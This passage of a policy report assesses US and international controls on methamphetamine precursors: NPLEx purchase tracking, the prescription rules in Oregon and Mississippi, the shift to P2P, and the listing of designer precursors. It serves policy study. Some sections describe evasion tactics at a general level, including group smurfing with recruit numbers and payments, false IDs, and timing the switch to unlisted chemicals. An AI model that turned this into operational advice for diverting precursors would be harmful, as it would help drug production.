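A paper logbook can enforce the limits only within one shop. To catch a customer who visited several pharmacies in an afternoon, a police officer would have to collect each pharmacy's logbook and compare the names.

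### What the first sales limits achieved

Despite this weakness, the early limits closed many labs. The DEA's national count of "lab incidents", which includes working labs, dump sites, and finds of chemicals or glassware, fell from more than 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007.

The sales limits can't have caused the whole fall, because it began before the state laws took effect. To estimate the laws' effect, Dobkin and colleagues used the fact that 35 states introduced restrictions at different times between 2004 and 2006. If one state's law started in January and another's in October, the second state's figures for the months in between suggest what would have happened in the first without a law.

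They estimated that the laws reduced the number of labs by 36 percent, and the 2014 journal version kept that figure. That is about five fewer discovered labs a month in a state that had been finding 14. The number of labs fell by 32 percent in the smallest size group and 54 percent in the next. The estimate for the largest labs was a 22 percent fall, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. States showed no unusual trend in the year before their laws began, which makes the comparison more believable. If the logbooks also helped police find labs, the true reduction was larger than 36 percent.

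Drug use did not fall after the laws. Positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not decline, and neither did drug arrests. Methamphetamine cost about $49 a gram on average before the laws, and the estimated change ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, depending on the statistical model. None of these estimates differed reliably from zero. By contrast, Dobkin and Nicosia had found that the price tripled after the closures of 1995.

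This is probably because local labs were not the main supplier. The DEA estimated that domestic labs able to make less than 10 pounds at a time supplied only 35 percent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, and imports from Mexico were growing as the state laws took effect.

The laws might have led some people to use less methamphetamine without changing the drug test results. The tests show whether someone has used the drug in the past few days, and a person who halves the dose will test positive for nearly as long. But a real shortage should also have raised the price, and the price did not rise.

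The study ends in early 2008, just as the number of labs was rising again. By 2010 the national count was back above 15,000. Officials told GAO that the two main causes were a new small-scale production method that needed less pseudoephedrine and the spread of smurfing.

### How NPLEx adds up purchases

States turned to electronic tracking to stop buyers going from shop to shop. The most widely used system is the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx). Suppose a customer in Tennessee has bought 7.2 grams of pseudoephedrine over the past three weeks, some of it in Florida, and now asks for a box containing 2.4 grams.

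1. The pharmacy checks the customer's photo identification and enters the details and the product.
2. NPLEx finds earlier purchases under the same identification in every member state and adds the new box, for a total of 9.6 grams.
3. Because 9.6 grams is above the limit, NPLEx tells the clerk to stop the sale. A 1.8-gram box would have brought the total to exactly 9 grams, and the sale could have gone ahead.
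4. NPLEx records the purchase or the block, and police can see it online at once.

The system can also block buyers who are too young or, in some states, have a methamphetamine conviction. A clerk can override a block in special cases, such as a threat of violence.

Police can search the records by person, identification or pharmacy. They can also put a watch on someone and receive an email whenever that person buys pseudoephedrine.

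Appriss, a software company, developed NPLEx and ran it at the time of GAO's study. The National Association of Drug Diversion Investigators (NADDI) administers the system and offers it free to states whose laws require real-time tracking. The manufacturers of pseudoephedrine products pay for it through their trade body, the Consumer Healthcare Products Association. They have a commercial reason to pay, because tracking keeps their products on sale without a prescription. Oregon and Mississippi chose to require prescriptions.

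Eleven states used NPLEx in 2011. By August 2013, 29 had committed to it, according to *2014 Follow-up Report* (Mattson, 2014), an update for Tennessee's comptroller.

NPLEx therefore adds up purchases across every pharmacy in every member state over 30 days, while the bank rule covers only one bank and one business day. But NPLEx still groups purchases by identification, so two people buying for the same lab count as separate customers.

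### Twenty buyers and no blocked sales

A methamphetamine maker who wants 180 grams of pseudoephedrine a month needs 20 people to buy 9 grams each. NPLEx would not block any of these purchases, because each buyer stays within the limit. Police in Tennessee call this "group smurfing".

Some states have lowered the limit, and a few have added a yearly one. The table shows how many buyers the same maker would need to get 180 grams every month for a year.

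| Limit for each buyer | Buyers needed |
|---|---|
| 9 grams in 30 days (federal law) | 20 |
| 7.2 grams in 30 days (Oklahoma, before its yearly limit) | 25 |
| 6 grams in 30 days (Minnesota) | 30 |
| 7.2 grams in 30 days and 24 grams a year (Kentucky) | 90 |

Lowering the monthly limit by a third means the maker needs only ten more recruits. Kentucky's yearly limit adds many more, because a recruit uses it up in less than four months and the maker has to find someone new. The yearly limit also affects people with year-round allergies, since 24 grams is roughly four months' supply of the once-a-day tablets.

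Makers pay enough that recruits are not hard to find. Mattson and Anderson cite an advisory board of police and prosecutors, which reported that smurfs received as much as $80 for a $7 box in 2010. GAO gives a resale price of $30 to $100. Many smurfs use methamphetamine and take their payment in the drug. Others have included relatives, students, and elderly and homeless people.

Suppose each box holds 3 grams. The daily limit then forces each of the 20 recruits to make three trips, for 60 boxes in all. The boxes cost $420 in stores, but the maker pays the recruits $80 per box, or $4,800 in total, and each recruit makes a profit of $219. The limit has raised the maker's cost per gram from about $2.30 to about $27. That is a real burden, and each extra recruit is another person who might talk to the police.

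Buyers with false IDs need fewer recruits. In 2012 a routine traffic stop led police in Tennessee to a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine in nine months. According to GAO, they had bought the maximum amount with every ID, and the tracking system had blocked only one purchase.

Eight people buying 9 grams a month each under their own names could have bought almost as much, 648 grams in nine months, without exceeding the limit. The false IDs may therefore have been useful mainly for hiding who was buying. The 664 grams averaged about 9.5 grams for each of the 70 IDs, so most of the identities probably appeared in the records only briefly.

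### What the blocked sales show

NPLEx has blocked many sales, but only a small share of all attempts. The first two rows of the table use Appriss's figures from GAO's report, and the last row uses Appriss's figures from Mattson and Anderson's report.

| Period and area | Purchases | Blocked attempts | Share of attempts blocked | Share of grams blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, 11 states | 15.5 million | 435,000 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
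| January to July 2012, 17 states | 18.7 million | 500,000 | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| January to October 2012, Tennessee | 1.5 million | 39,000 | 2.6% | 3.5% |

A blocked sale does not necessarily prevent diversion, because the customer may have had a long cold or may have sent a friend to buy the box an hour later. The count of blocks is also unreliable, because some pharmacies' own computers stop sales without reporting them to NPLEx as blocks, and one pharmacy system reported some attempts twice.

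A low share of blocked purchases could mean that few people were buying for labs or that most of them knew how to stay under the limit. Tennessee's records point to the second explanation. Police there have a database, the Tennessee Methamphetamine Intelligence System, which flags buyers who have exceeded the limit before or have another known link to methamphetamine, such as an arrest. From January to September 2012, flagged buyers accounted for 12 percent of the driving licences used to buy pseudoephedrine and 33 percent of the grams sold.

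In the first half of 2012, these buyers bought an average of 9.5 grams each, compared with 3 grams for other customers. The law allowed them 54 grams each over that period, and a limit on individuals does little to restrict people who typically buy less than a fifth of it.

Flagged purchases stayed fairly level from month to month, while other customers' purchases rose and fell with the cold and allergy season. This suggests that flagged buyers weren't mostly treating colds. But a flag doesn't prove that a purchase went to a lab, since someone with an old drug arrest may also buy the medicine for a cold.

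The manufacturers' association estimated that methamphetamine makers got only 3 to 5 percent of the pseudoephedrine that shops sold, while Tennessee's drug task force estimated 30 to 70 percent. The industry's estimate is low because it counts purchases below the limit as honest even when the buyer tried to exceed it, and it leaves out group smurfing and false IDs. It is therefore close to an estimate of the diversion NPLEx already stops. The task force's figures are also uncertain because they depend partly on officers' experience, but the flagged sales support a share closer to 30 percent, at least in Tennessee.

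The industry also pointed out that sales follow population more closely than they follow labs. Texas had 10.8 percent of national sales and less than 1 percent of lab incidents, while Tennessee had 2.8 percent of sales and 10 percent of incidents. High sales therefore don't prove that there are labs nearby. But smurfs can supply labs elsewhere, and GAO describes brokers who bought boxes from smurfing groups and resold them to large labs in California. Within Tennessee, areas where flagged buyers bought more pseudoephedrine per person had more labs, while other customers' purchases had no significant relationship with the number of labs.

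### Labs in the states that tracked longest

If electronic tracking kept pseudoephedrine away from labs, the effect should have appeared first in Oklahoma, Kentucky and Tennessee. GAO examined these three states because they had used electronic tracking the longest. The table's figures for 2004 to 2011 are from GAO, and those for 2012 are from Mattson.

| State | Tracking began | Incidents in 2004 | 2007 | 2011 | 2012 |
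|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 | 791 |
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 | 1,015 |
| Tennessee | 2005 or 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 | 1,717 |

Tennessee's early system collected records from pharmacies that volunteered them and did not block sales. The state made NPLEx compulsory in January 2012. Kentucky is a better test, because its system blocked sales from the start and became the model for NPLEx. Kentucky's count still rose more than fivefold between 2007 and 2011.

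These counts are a poor measure of how much methamphetamine people made. A maker who works in small batches leaves more sites for police to find, and tracking may help police find them. The counts also depend on cleanup funding. When federal money for cleaning up labs ran out in February 2011, Tennessee's monthly average dropped from 204 incidents to 81, apparently because police looked less hard for labs that their own departments would have to pay to clean up.

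Comparisons of states with and without tracking avoid some of these problems but still show no clear benefit. Between 2007 and 2010, incidents rose in all ten states with the most labs, and Mattson and Anderson found that the four with tracking did no better than the others. Between 2010 and 2012, among states that had adopted NPLEx, incidents rose by 72 percent in Illinois and 35 percent in Indiana but fell by 37 percent in Florida and 31 percent in Michigan. They rose by 85 percent in Ohio, which had no statewide tracking. Mattson called the evidence on all these controls inconclusive.

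Among tracking states, Arkansas had the largest fall in incidents, at 86 percent. It had used another blocking system since 2008, but in 2011 it limited sales mostly to people with Arkansas identification and required pharmacists to judge whether each buyer had a medical need. Some large chains, including Walmart, stopped selling the products there without a prescription. The timing suggests that the 2011 rules mattered more than the tracking, though one state isn't enough evidence to be sure.

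The survey evidence is weaker still. In Tennessee, 76 percent of the pharmacists who answered a comptroller's survey thought NPLEx was effective at reducing diversion, while 65 percent of the police agencies that answered saw no change in their meth lab problem. Only about a third of each group replied. The big pharmacy chains, five of which made 87 percent of the state's pseudoephedrine sales, did not let their pharmacists take part.

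The evidence best supports the view that purchase limits at the counter reduced the number of small labs at first, and that tracking did little to stop their return. In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Blemings and Cunningham (2024) take a similar view of precursor controls in general. They think the controls were probably worth their cost initially, but that producers later adjusted their supply and weakened the effect.

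### Whether the log helps to catch people

Defenders of NPLEx say that blocking sales is only part of its purpose, because the records also help police find and convict people. NADDI's *Tennessee's Stop-Sale System Achieves Significant Results In Battle Against Meth* (2014) makes both claims. It reports that the system blocked more than 47,651 grams in Tennessee in the first seven months of 2014. The state's figure for the same months of 2012 was about 79,500 grams, so the amount blocked had fallen by about 40 percent. That might mean fewer people were trying to divert pseudoephedrine, or that those who tried had become better at staying under the limit.

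The records have sometimes produced leads. A Tennessee task force put a watch on a person it already suspected, received an email when that person bought pseudoephedrine, and found that the person had sold it to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi. In Iowa, police used the records after finding a suspect, to help estimate how much pseudoephedrine the suspect had diverted and to identify which shops to ask for video of the purchases.

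Searching a central log is better than driving from shop to shop to read paper ones. But some officers told GAO they found labs mainly through informants, complaints and traffic stops, and used the log only to build the case afterwards. These examples don't show how many convictions depended on the log.

Blocking a sale can also deprive the police of a lead. Under Tennessee's older system, a person could exceed the limit, and the excess purchase gave officers grounds for an arrest or a search warrant. NPLEx blocks the purchase, so the person doesn't exceed the limit. Officers in Tennessee and Indiana said this had slowed investigations.

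Tennessee tried to get both benefits by sending NPLEx records to its older police database. Officers could then see repeated attempts and purchases close to the limit. But the head of the drug task force noted that people whose purchases NPLEx blocked might never appear on the list of suspects.

False IDs make the logs less reliable. The advisory board of police and prosecutors said prosecutors increasingly wanted eyewitnesses or surveillance before filing charges, because the name in the log might not be the buyer's. An investigation can therefore be expensive even though searching the log costs almost nothing.

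### Looking for groups of buyers

The log records who bought what, where and when, along with the buyers' addresses, which is much of what police would need to find a group. GAO mentions automated tools for monitoring suspicious buying patterns, but the reports it describes each cover a single person, ID or pharmacy. Its example of a successful watch began with someone the police already suspected.

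A program could search for people who keep buying at the same pharmacies at the same times as each other. Tennessee pharmacies recorded about 147,000 purchases a month in 2012. If the program flagged every purchase made within ten minutes of a stranger's at the same pharmacy, and 2 percent of honest purchases fit that pattern by chance, police would get more than 2,900 false alarms a month.

The program would raise far fewer false alarms if it flagged two people only when they bought within ten minutes of each other at three different pharmacies in one month. Unrelated customers would almost never do that, while smurfs who share a car might do it every week. The smurfs could avoid detection by travelling separately, but this would take more time and petrol. Couples who shop together would still trigger some alarms, so an officer would have to look at each case before acting.

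False IDs make such links harder to see, because the same two people can appear under new names at every pharmacy. But a false ID may appear for the first time, reach the 9-gram limit within a month and then disappear. That pattern is unusual, given that 80 percent of Tennessee's buyers bought less than 5 grams in six months. One such ID could belong to a visitor from another state with a bad sinus infection, but dozens of them at neighbouring pharmacies would give police a good reason to ask for the video.

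## Prescription-only pseudoephedrine in Oregon and Mississippi

Twenty recruited buyers can get past NPLEx because each needs only an ID and a running total below the limit. If pseudoephedrine requires a prescription, each buyer also has to give a doctor a believable reason for wanting it. Oregon began requiring a prescription in July 2006 and Mississippi in July 2010.

*Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse* (Freeman, Talbert and Troske, 2016) counts more than 100 prescription-only bills in 27 states since 2010, but Oregon and Mississippi were still the only states that required a prescription. In Missouri, 63 cities and counties had passed their own prescription requirements by the end of 2012.

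### What the doctor changes

Neither state limited how much pseudoephedrine a doctor could prescribe, so a doctor's judgement about each buyer replaced a fixed purchase limit. Splitting a purchase among 20 people no longer kept anyone under a limit, and all 20 had to persuade a doctor. But a meth maker who found one careless or corrupt doctor could in principle get more from a single prescription than a recruited buyer could purchase in a month under a limit.

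Both states eventually recorded these prescriptions in a database where doctors and pharmacists can look up what a patient has already received. Oregon's database did not start until 2011, so for five years doctors there had no central record to check.

Doctors often made only a light check, since patients could get a prescription by telephone or fax. But police in Oregon and Mississippi told GAO that they knew of no lab supplied through forged prescriptions, improper prescribing or patients who went from doctor to doctor. In one Missouri county with a local prescription requirement, investigators found prescribed pseudoephedrine at three or more labs, but no sign that anyone had obtained it in those ways. Meth makers may have had little reason to try, because they could drive to a state that didn't require a prescription.

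### The dispute over Oregon

The prescription rule was Oregon's third restriction in under two years, according to *Pre and Post Pseudoephedrine Control Oregon Meth Lab Incident Statistics* (2019), a fact sheet from the Association of Oregon Counties. From 15 November 2004, shops had to keep most pseudoephedrine products behind the counter and ask for photo identification. From 14 May 2005, shops had to keep them behind a pharmacy counter and log each sale. The prescription requirement followed on 1 July 2006.

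Police reported 632 lab incidents in Oregon in 2004, 232 in 2005, 67 in 2006 and 11 in 2011. How much of this decline the prescription rule caused is disputed.

The best-known objection comes from a study by the consultants Chris Stomberg and Arun Sharma, summarised in Cascade Policy Institute's *Requiring a Prescription for Cold Medicine Has Not Reduced Meth Use* (2012). The study found that most of the fall came before the rule, and that six nearby states without such a rule saw similar declines. The manufacturers' association that pays for NPLEx also paid for the study, as CHPA (2012) disclosed. This funding is a reason to check the figures, but they hold up on the main point.

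Cascade's founder, Steve Buckstein, later overstated the decline when he told Oregon legislators that incidents had dropped 89 percent by the time the law took effect. That figure compares 2004 with all of 2006, and the rule applied for half of that year. Incidents had fallen 63 percent by the end of 2005.

GAO, which examined the question at the request of two US senators, came to the opposite conclusion. It used a difference-in-differences model, which compares the change in Oregon with the change in states that had no prescription rule:

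effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (other states after − other states before)

GAO measured lab incidents per 100,000 people on a logarithmic scale, so the formula compares percentage changes. GAO also adjusted for region, distance from Mexico, population make-up, police numbers, drug arrests, people in drug treatment and federal money for lab cleanup. The method assumes that, after these adjustments, Oregon's rate of lab incidents would have changed by the same percentage as the other states' without its law.

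A rough comparison without the adjustments shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption. The table uses GAO's counts for 2005, the last full year before the rule, and 2010. In Nevada, for example, incidents in 2010 were 15 percent of the 2005 count, and in Oregon they were 9 percent. Nine is 60 percent of 15, so if Oregon would have followed Nevada's trend without the rule, the rule cut incidents by 40 percent.

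| Comparison | Incidents in 2005 | Incidents in 2010 | Change | Implied effect of Oregon's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 232 | 21 | −91% | |
| Washington | 547 | 46 | −92% | 8% more incidents |
| Nevada | 86 | 13 | −85% | 40% fewer |
| California | 510 | 206 | −60% | 78% fewer |
| Idaho | 35 | 19 | −46% | 83% fewer |
| All of the US except Oregon | 17,634 | 15,293 | −13% | 90% fewer |

Meth labs came back in the Midwest and South after 2007 but not in the West. So Oregon's prescription rule looks very effective when the state is compared with the whole country, but it seems to have had no effect when the comparison is with Washington.

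GAO estimated that the rule cut lab incidents by 97 percent, which it reported as "over 90 percent". That estimate is hard to believe. Oregon averaged 32 incidents a year from 2007 to 2010. If those were the 3 percent or so that remained after the rule, Oregon would otherwise have had about 1,240 a year, nearly twice its 2004 peak.

GAO acknowledged that its model might leave out relevant factors, and that states pass such laws in response to the problem being measured. As a check, GAO compared Oregon with a weighted average of other states. This comparison also suggested a reduction, but the average had matched Oregon so poorly before 2006 that GAO did not report the reduction's size.

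The two studies also used different data. Stomberg and Sharma counted 467 incidents in Oregon in 2004, while GAO reported 632. During 2012, after Stomberg and Sharma's study came out, DEA added more than 30,000 past incidents to its national database.

Oregon's experience probably can't settle whether requiring a prescription reduces the number of meth labs. The federal sales limits arrived within months of the state's rule, and by then few labs were left to prevent.

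### Mississippi is a better test

Mississippi had many labs when its rule began, four years after the federal limits took effect. Lab incidents there rose from 182 in 2007 to 960 in 2009. They dipped to 937 in 2010, when the rule applied for half the year, and fell to 321 in 2011.

Part of that fall may reflect a drop in reporting, because federal cleanup money ran out that year and police reported fewer labs. Incidents also fell by more than half in Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana between 2009 and 2011, but rose by 56 percent in Tennessee. The rough method used for Oregon would attribute a 22 to 27 percent reduction to Mississippi's rule when compared with the first three states, or 79 percent when compared with Tennessee.

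Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, used an algorithm to find the blend of states that most resembled Mississippi before the law in lab seizures, unemployment and several other respects. They compared Mississippi with that blend, which was 29 percent Tennessee, 27 percent District of Columbia, 24 percent Missouri and 20 percent Kentucky.

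Over the next two years police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, while the blend had 3,403. That is a reduction of 2,637 labs, or 77 percent. The researchers then ran the same test on 48 other states and the District of Columbia, none of which had passed such a law in the period. None showed as large a fall relative to its own blend, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (The National Science Foundation, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Tulane University paid for the work.)

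The 77 percent estimate is probably too high. An algorithm chose the comparison states, which kept researchers from picking the ones that suited them. But it chose Tennessee, Missouri and Kentucky, where labs kept multiplying, and left out the three neighbours where incidents fell.

Two other facts suggest that the effect was still large. In southeastern Missouri, which has most of the towns with local prescription rules, incidents fell by nearly half between 2010 and 2011 while the state's total rose by 7 percent. Missouri runs its own cleanup programme, so the shortage of federal money should have mattered less there. Mississippi's count kept falling after the federal money returned, to two incidents in 2014, according to Carnevale Associates' *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015), a study that the White House drug policy office funded.

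### Missing boxes and trips across the border

Mississippi's pharmacies sold or dispensed about 749,000 packages of pseudoephedrine products in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, a 74 percent drop. These figures exclude over-the-counter sales at Walmart, which does not share them.

Sales of phenylephrine products, the decongestants that stayed on open shelves, fell by 4 percent. If people with colds had been buying all 558,000 of the missing packages, many of them should have switched to phenylephrine. Some may have gone without or thought it useless, and a manufacturer had recalled several of the products. But the figures would also make sense if many of the missing packages had been going to meth labs.

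Others bought their medicine in neighboring states. NPLEx recorded more than 172,000 purchases made with Mississippi identification in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee up to July 2012. Even if all of them had taken place in 2011, they would account for less than a third of the missing packages.

Oregonians also made more than 30,000 purchases of pseudoephedrine in neighbouring states between mid-October 2011 and the end of August 2012. Oregon pharmacies were filling about 10,000 prescriptions a month at the time, so there were roughly two purchases across the border for every seven prescriptions. Many of these buyers presumably just had colds. But when Oregon police could trace the pseudoephedrine found at a meth lab, it had always come from a neighbouring state, usually Washington.

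A shared log doesn't stop Mississippi residents from avoiding their state's prescription rule by buying in Alabama, because it lets them buy as much as Alabama's limit allows. In 2012 Alabama began requiring a prescription from people who live in a state that requires one, so Mississippi residents needed one in Alabama too. Pharmacies applied the rule using the ID check they already made.

### The case for easy access

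Patients complain that they now need a doctor to get a cheap remedy for a blocked nose. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013) reports a poll for the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America in which 63 percent of asthma and allergy patients opposed a prescription rule. The Foundation cited the cost of medicines and appointments. Another patients' group, Allergy and Asthma Network Mothers of Asthmatics, supported the rule and said that in 28 years no patient had told it of relying on over-the-counter decongestant tablets.

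Some pharmacists thought the rule would raise healthcare costs and preferred electronic tracking, according to Drug Topics. Manufacturers added that employers would lose working hours. They also considered phenylephrine a poor replacement because a dose lasts about four hours, while some pseudoephedrine tablets last 12 or 24. In 2007, a Food and Drug Administration advisory committee judged phenylephrine effective at the usual dose, but another committee concluded in 2023 that it doesn't work when swallowed, which considerably strengthens the patients' case.

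GAO could not measure the rule's cost to patients, but it thought the full price of getting the drug, including time and doctors' fees, had probably risen, especially for people without insurance. Medical associations in both states reported no noticeable increase in doctors' workloads, and the pharmacy boards received few or no complaints. These reports are mildly reassuring, but they would not include patients who put up with a blocked nose without complaining.

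### The case from police and fire victims

Police and burn doctors start with the harm that methamphetamine labs do to people in the home. In August 2009, according to U.S. Pharmacist, a one-year-old girl had burns on 40 percent of her body after what authorities suspected was a lab explosion near her playpen in a mobile home. In Kentucky that year, a 20-month-old boy died after drinking drain cleaner left over from making methamphetamine.

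Tennessee removed 1,625 children from homes with meth labs between 2007 and 2011 and spent about $70 million on their foster care. After Mississippi began requiring prescriptions, the number of children the state recorded as endangered by drugs fell 81 percent in a year. An Oregon official told GAO that the state had not removed a child from a home with an active lab since 2007.

Police need protective suits and several officers to handle a meth lab, and they spend hours guarding the toxic waste. One Indiana agency said each lab cost it more than $2,000, and removing the waste typically costs another $2,500 to $10,000. An Oregon police chief said labs had become so rare that his department no longer kept a special team for them.

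A rough calculation can compare the rule's cost to patients with its benefits. Mississippi's pharmacies filled about 170,000 more pseudoephedrine prescriptions in 2011 than in 2009. If the rule prevented 1,300 labs a year, as Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies, that is about 130 extra prescriptions per lab prevented. If a prescription obtained by telephone costs the patient $20 in time and fees, preventing a lab costs patients about $2,600, which is less than police and cleanup crews would have spent on it. If every patient had to visit a doctor at a cost of $100, the figure would be about $13,000, and the justification for the rule would depend on the value of preventing burns and harm to children.

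If the rule caused a reduction of 22 percent instead of 77, preventing one lab would take nearly 1,600 prescriptions, a much less favourable result. The calculation also leaves out everyone who went without the medicine.

### Why the states gave up the rule

The benefit of requiring prescriptions shrank as meth labs disappeared from states with and without the rule. Oregon police found seven labs in 2014. Even if the rule was still preventing another 20 labs a year, which is a generous guess for that time, Oregonians were getting roughly 6,000 pseudoephedrine prescriptions for every lab prevented.

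Opponents made this argument to Oregon's legislature for years. *Oregon Meth Lab Decline Is Not Unique*, a set of slides from 2019, pointed out that police seized an average of seven labs a year in Oregon from 2012 to 2017 and only three in Idaho, which used NPLEx. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Oregon has more people and started with many more labs. By the slides' figures, seizures since 2005 had fallen by 98 percent in Oregon and 82 percent in Idaho. Still, there were not many labs left for a prescription rule to prevent in either state.

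Both legislatures ended the prescription requirement in 2021, Oregon with House Bill 2648 and Mississippi with House Bill 479. Since 1 January 2022, adults in both states have been able to buy pseudoephedrine at a pharmacy by showing identification, and the pharmacy records the sale electronically.

New Zealand also made pseudoephedrine prescription-only, in 2011, and let pharmacists sell it without a prescription again in 2024. Police tests of wastewater suggest that New Zealanders used about twice as much methamphetamine in 2024 as in 2023. Cold tablets are an unlikely cause, because the medicine returned to pharmacies only partway through the year and large shipments of finished methamphetamine from abroad had become the main source long before.

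### Prescription or logbook

Carnevale Associates called the link between the prescription laws and the fall in labs "spurious", partly because methamphetamine remained plentiful in both states. But a law can close small labs without making the drug scarce, so its effects on labs, supply and use are separate questions. The firm's stronger argument is that cheap imports may have driven local makers out of business. However, imports were also available in Tennessee, where the number of labs was still rising in 2011.

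A prescription rule probably does more than a log to reduce the number of small labs. The Mississippi study comes close to comparing the two approaches directly. Apart from the District of Columbia, where police found only three labs in ten years, its comparison blend consisted almost entirely of states that were tracking sales electronically or adopted tracking during the study. However, a log is much easier on patients, and a prescription rule is less effective when a neighboring state has only a log.

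Neither approach seems to have made methamphetamine scarce. Cunningham and colleagues found no effect on its price in Mississippi, whereas the 1995 closures had raised it sharply. The small labs they studied produced at most 200 doses a batch, and about 80 percent of the methamphetamine that Americans used came from Mexico. Prices in a single state are an imperfect test because dealers can bring in more from elsewhere, but that would also keep the drug available to users.

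The evidence on drug use is mixed and comes mostly from Oregon. Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University linked the state's law to fewer methamphetamine-related medical problems, according to Medical Xpress (2010). Surveys suggest that past-year methamphetamine use among Oregonians fell from about 1.6 percent before the rule to 1 percent by 2013. But methamphetamine treatment admissions fell by 23 percent between 2006 and 2009 both in Oregon and in the rest of the country, so it is hard to credit a rule that only Oregon had. Methamphetamine-related deaths in Oregon began rising in 2007 and reached their highest level in 2014, when police found seven labs.

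## Substitution: how makers moved to chemicals that were not listed

By 2014 the large Mexican producers, who supplied most of the American market, had switched from pseudoephedrine to another precursor, 1-phenyl-2-propanone (P2P), so the rules for buying pseudoephedrine at American pharmacies did not affect them.

### From pseudoephedrine to P2P

Many American makers used P2P in the 1970s. In 1980 the US government placed it under strict control, and they moved to ephedrine, which was then easy to buy. Later controls on ephedrine pushed them to pseudoephedrine.

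Mexico's government began cutting pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, stopped issuing import permits in 2007 and banned almost all use of the medicine in 2008. These restrictions hurt Mexican producers at first. According to DEA figures, the price per pure gram of methamphetamine in the United States nearly doubled during 2007, and average purity fell.

The shortage ended within a few years. DEA chemists can usually tell from the impurities in a sample which precursor its maker started with. Few of their samples were made from P2P in 2007, but most were by 2010, and more than nine in ten were by 2012. By then average purity was above 90 percent, and a pure gram cost less than it had before Mexico's restrictions.

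P2P has been in Table I since states agreed the 1988 Convention, so producers couldn't simply order it from a chemical company. They made it themselves from other chemicals, some of which were easier to buy. INCB calls these chemicals "pre-precursors". Regulators face this difficulty with every precursor, because each has precursors of its own, and those further back tend to have more ordinary uses. A government that kept extending controls back along the chain would eventually have to require licences from ordinary businesses such as paint makers.

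Mexico's restrictions seem to have made methamphetamine more expensive and weaker for about two years, whereas prices stayed high for only a few months after the supplier closures of 1995. But the American retail limits and Mexican police action against traffickers came in the same years, so the effect can't all be attributed to the import ban.

Governments now see the Mexican methods in South Asia and southern Africa as well, allegedly with the involvement of Mexican trafficking organisations, according to the International Narcotics Control Board's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025).

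### Designer precursors

Some makers go further and commission chemicals designed to avoid the lists. These "designer" precursors are close chemical relatives of controlled ones and usually have no recognised legitimate use. A "masked" precursor is a controlled precursor that has been chemically altered so that the buyer can easily convert it back. An exporter can declare either kind accurately on a customs form and still be supplying a drug lab. Chip companies have similarly designed chips to fall just under an American export limit.

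States have responded by adding to the treaty's tables. The counts below follow the drug groups in INCB's presentation to the chemical industry.

| Year states voted | Amphetamine and methamphetamine precursors added | MDMA (ecstasy) precursors added | Fentanyl precursors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
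| 2024 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

States have placed 28 chemicals under international control since 2014, more than half of the 51 now controlled. They had listed the other 23 by 2000 and added none between then and 2014.

The first column of additions shows most clearly how governments kept listing new chemicals as makers switched to them. States listed a designer precursor called APAAN in 2014, then its relatives APAA in 2019 and MAPA in 2020. The nine chemicals added in 2024 belong to a different group, made up of P-2-P methyl glycidic acid and eight of its esters (a common kind of chemical variant). By November 2024, when none of that group was yet under international control, governments had reported seizing almost 56 tons of it.

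### How long it takes to list a chemical

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted for the 2024 additions on 19 March, and the controls took effect 259 days later, on 3 December. Most of that time was a 180-day period that starts when the UN Secretary-General informs governments of the decision. Customs officers will not have separate codes for the new chemicals until the next edition of the Harmonized System, due in 2028. Until then, INCB is asking governments to adopt interim codes voluntarily.

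The European Union's latest listing was no quicker, taking at least 20 months from the first push for it to the date it applied. Polish police began pushing for it in 2024, according to CBŚP's *Od operacji do legislacji* (2026). The EU's drugs agency (EUDA) assessed the chemicals in 2025, and the Commission published the regulation on 28 April 2026. It applied from 18 September. The regulation controls nine chemicals, eight linked to four synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants, and one linked to amphetamine, according to EUDA (2026).

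Honest companies need the last few months of delay to apply for licences, but makers get the same notice. If a maker starts looking on the day of the UN vote and needs six months to find a replacement and a supplier for it, he is ready about two and a half months before the control applies, having paid for some research but without any break in his supply.

Listing a chemical interrupts production only if makers need more time to find a replacement than they get between the announcement and the listing taking effect. Regulators can shorten this notice period, make replacements harder to find, or use a control that doesn't depend on the name of the chemical.

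| Control | How a maker can get round it | Main burden on honest trade |
|---|---|---|
| List one chemical | Switch to a close relative | Licences and records for that chemical |
| List a whole family | Find a chemical outside it, or start a step further back | Checking products against a definition |
| Voluntary watch list | Find a seller who ignores it | Small |
| Catch-all duty on suspicious sales | Look like an ordinary customer | Judging each order |
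| Monitor equipment | Buy once, or second-hand | Checks on common machinery |

### Listing whole families

In 2024 the UN moved towards controlling chemicals by family. It voted on two series of closely related designer precursors together, 16 chemicals in all, and put the esters in a footnote to their parent substance. The longer list still consists of named chemicals.

A family definition describes a base molecule and the changes that someone might make to it. Every chemical that fits is controlled, whether or not anyone has made it yet. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and recently China have extended their controls to families or derivatives, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

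The size of a family depends heavily on how many changes the definition allows. In an invented example, if a maker could alter a base molecule in three places and the definition allows four versions of each, it covers 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 chemicals. With four places and six versions of each, it covers 1,296. Makers have more difficulty finding a substitute outside the larger family, but customs laboratories must be able to recognise every chemical in it, and sellers must be able to tell whether they stock one.

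### The European Commission's proposal

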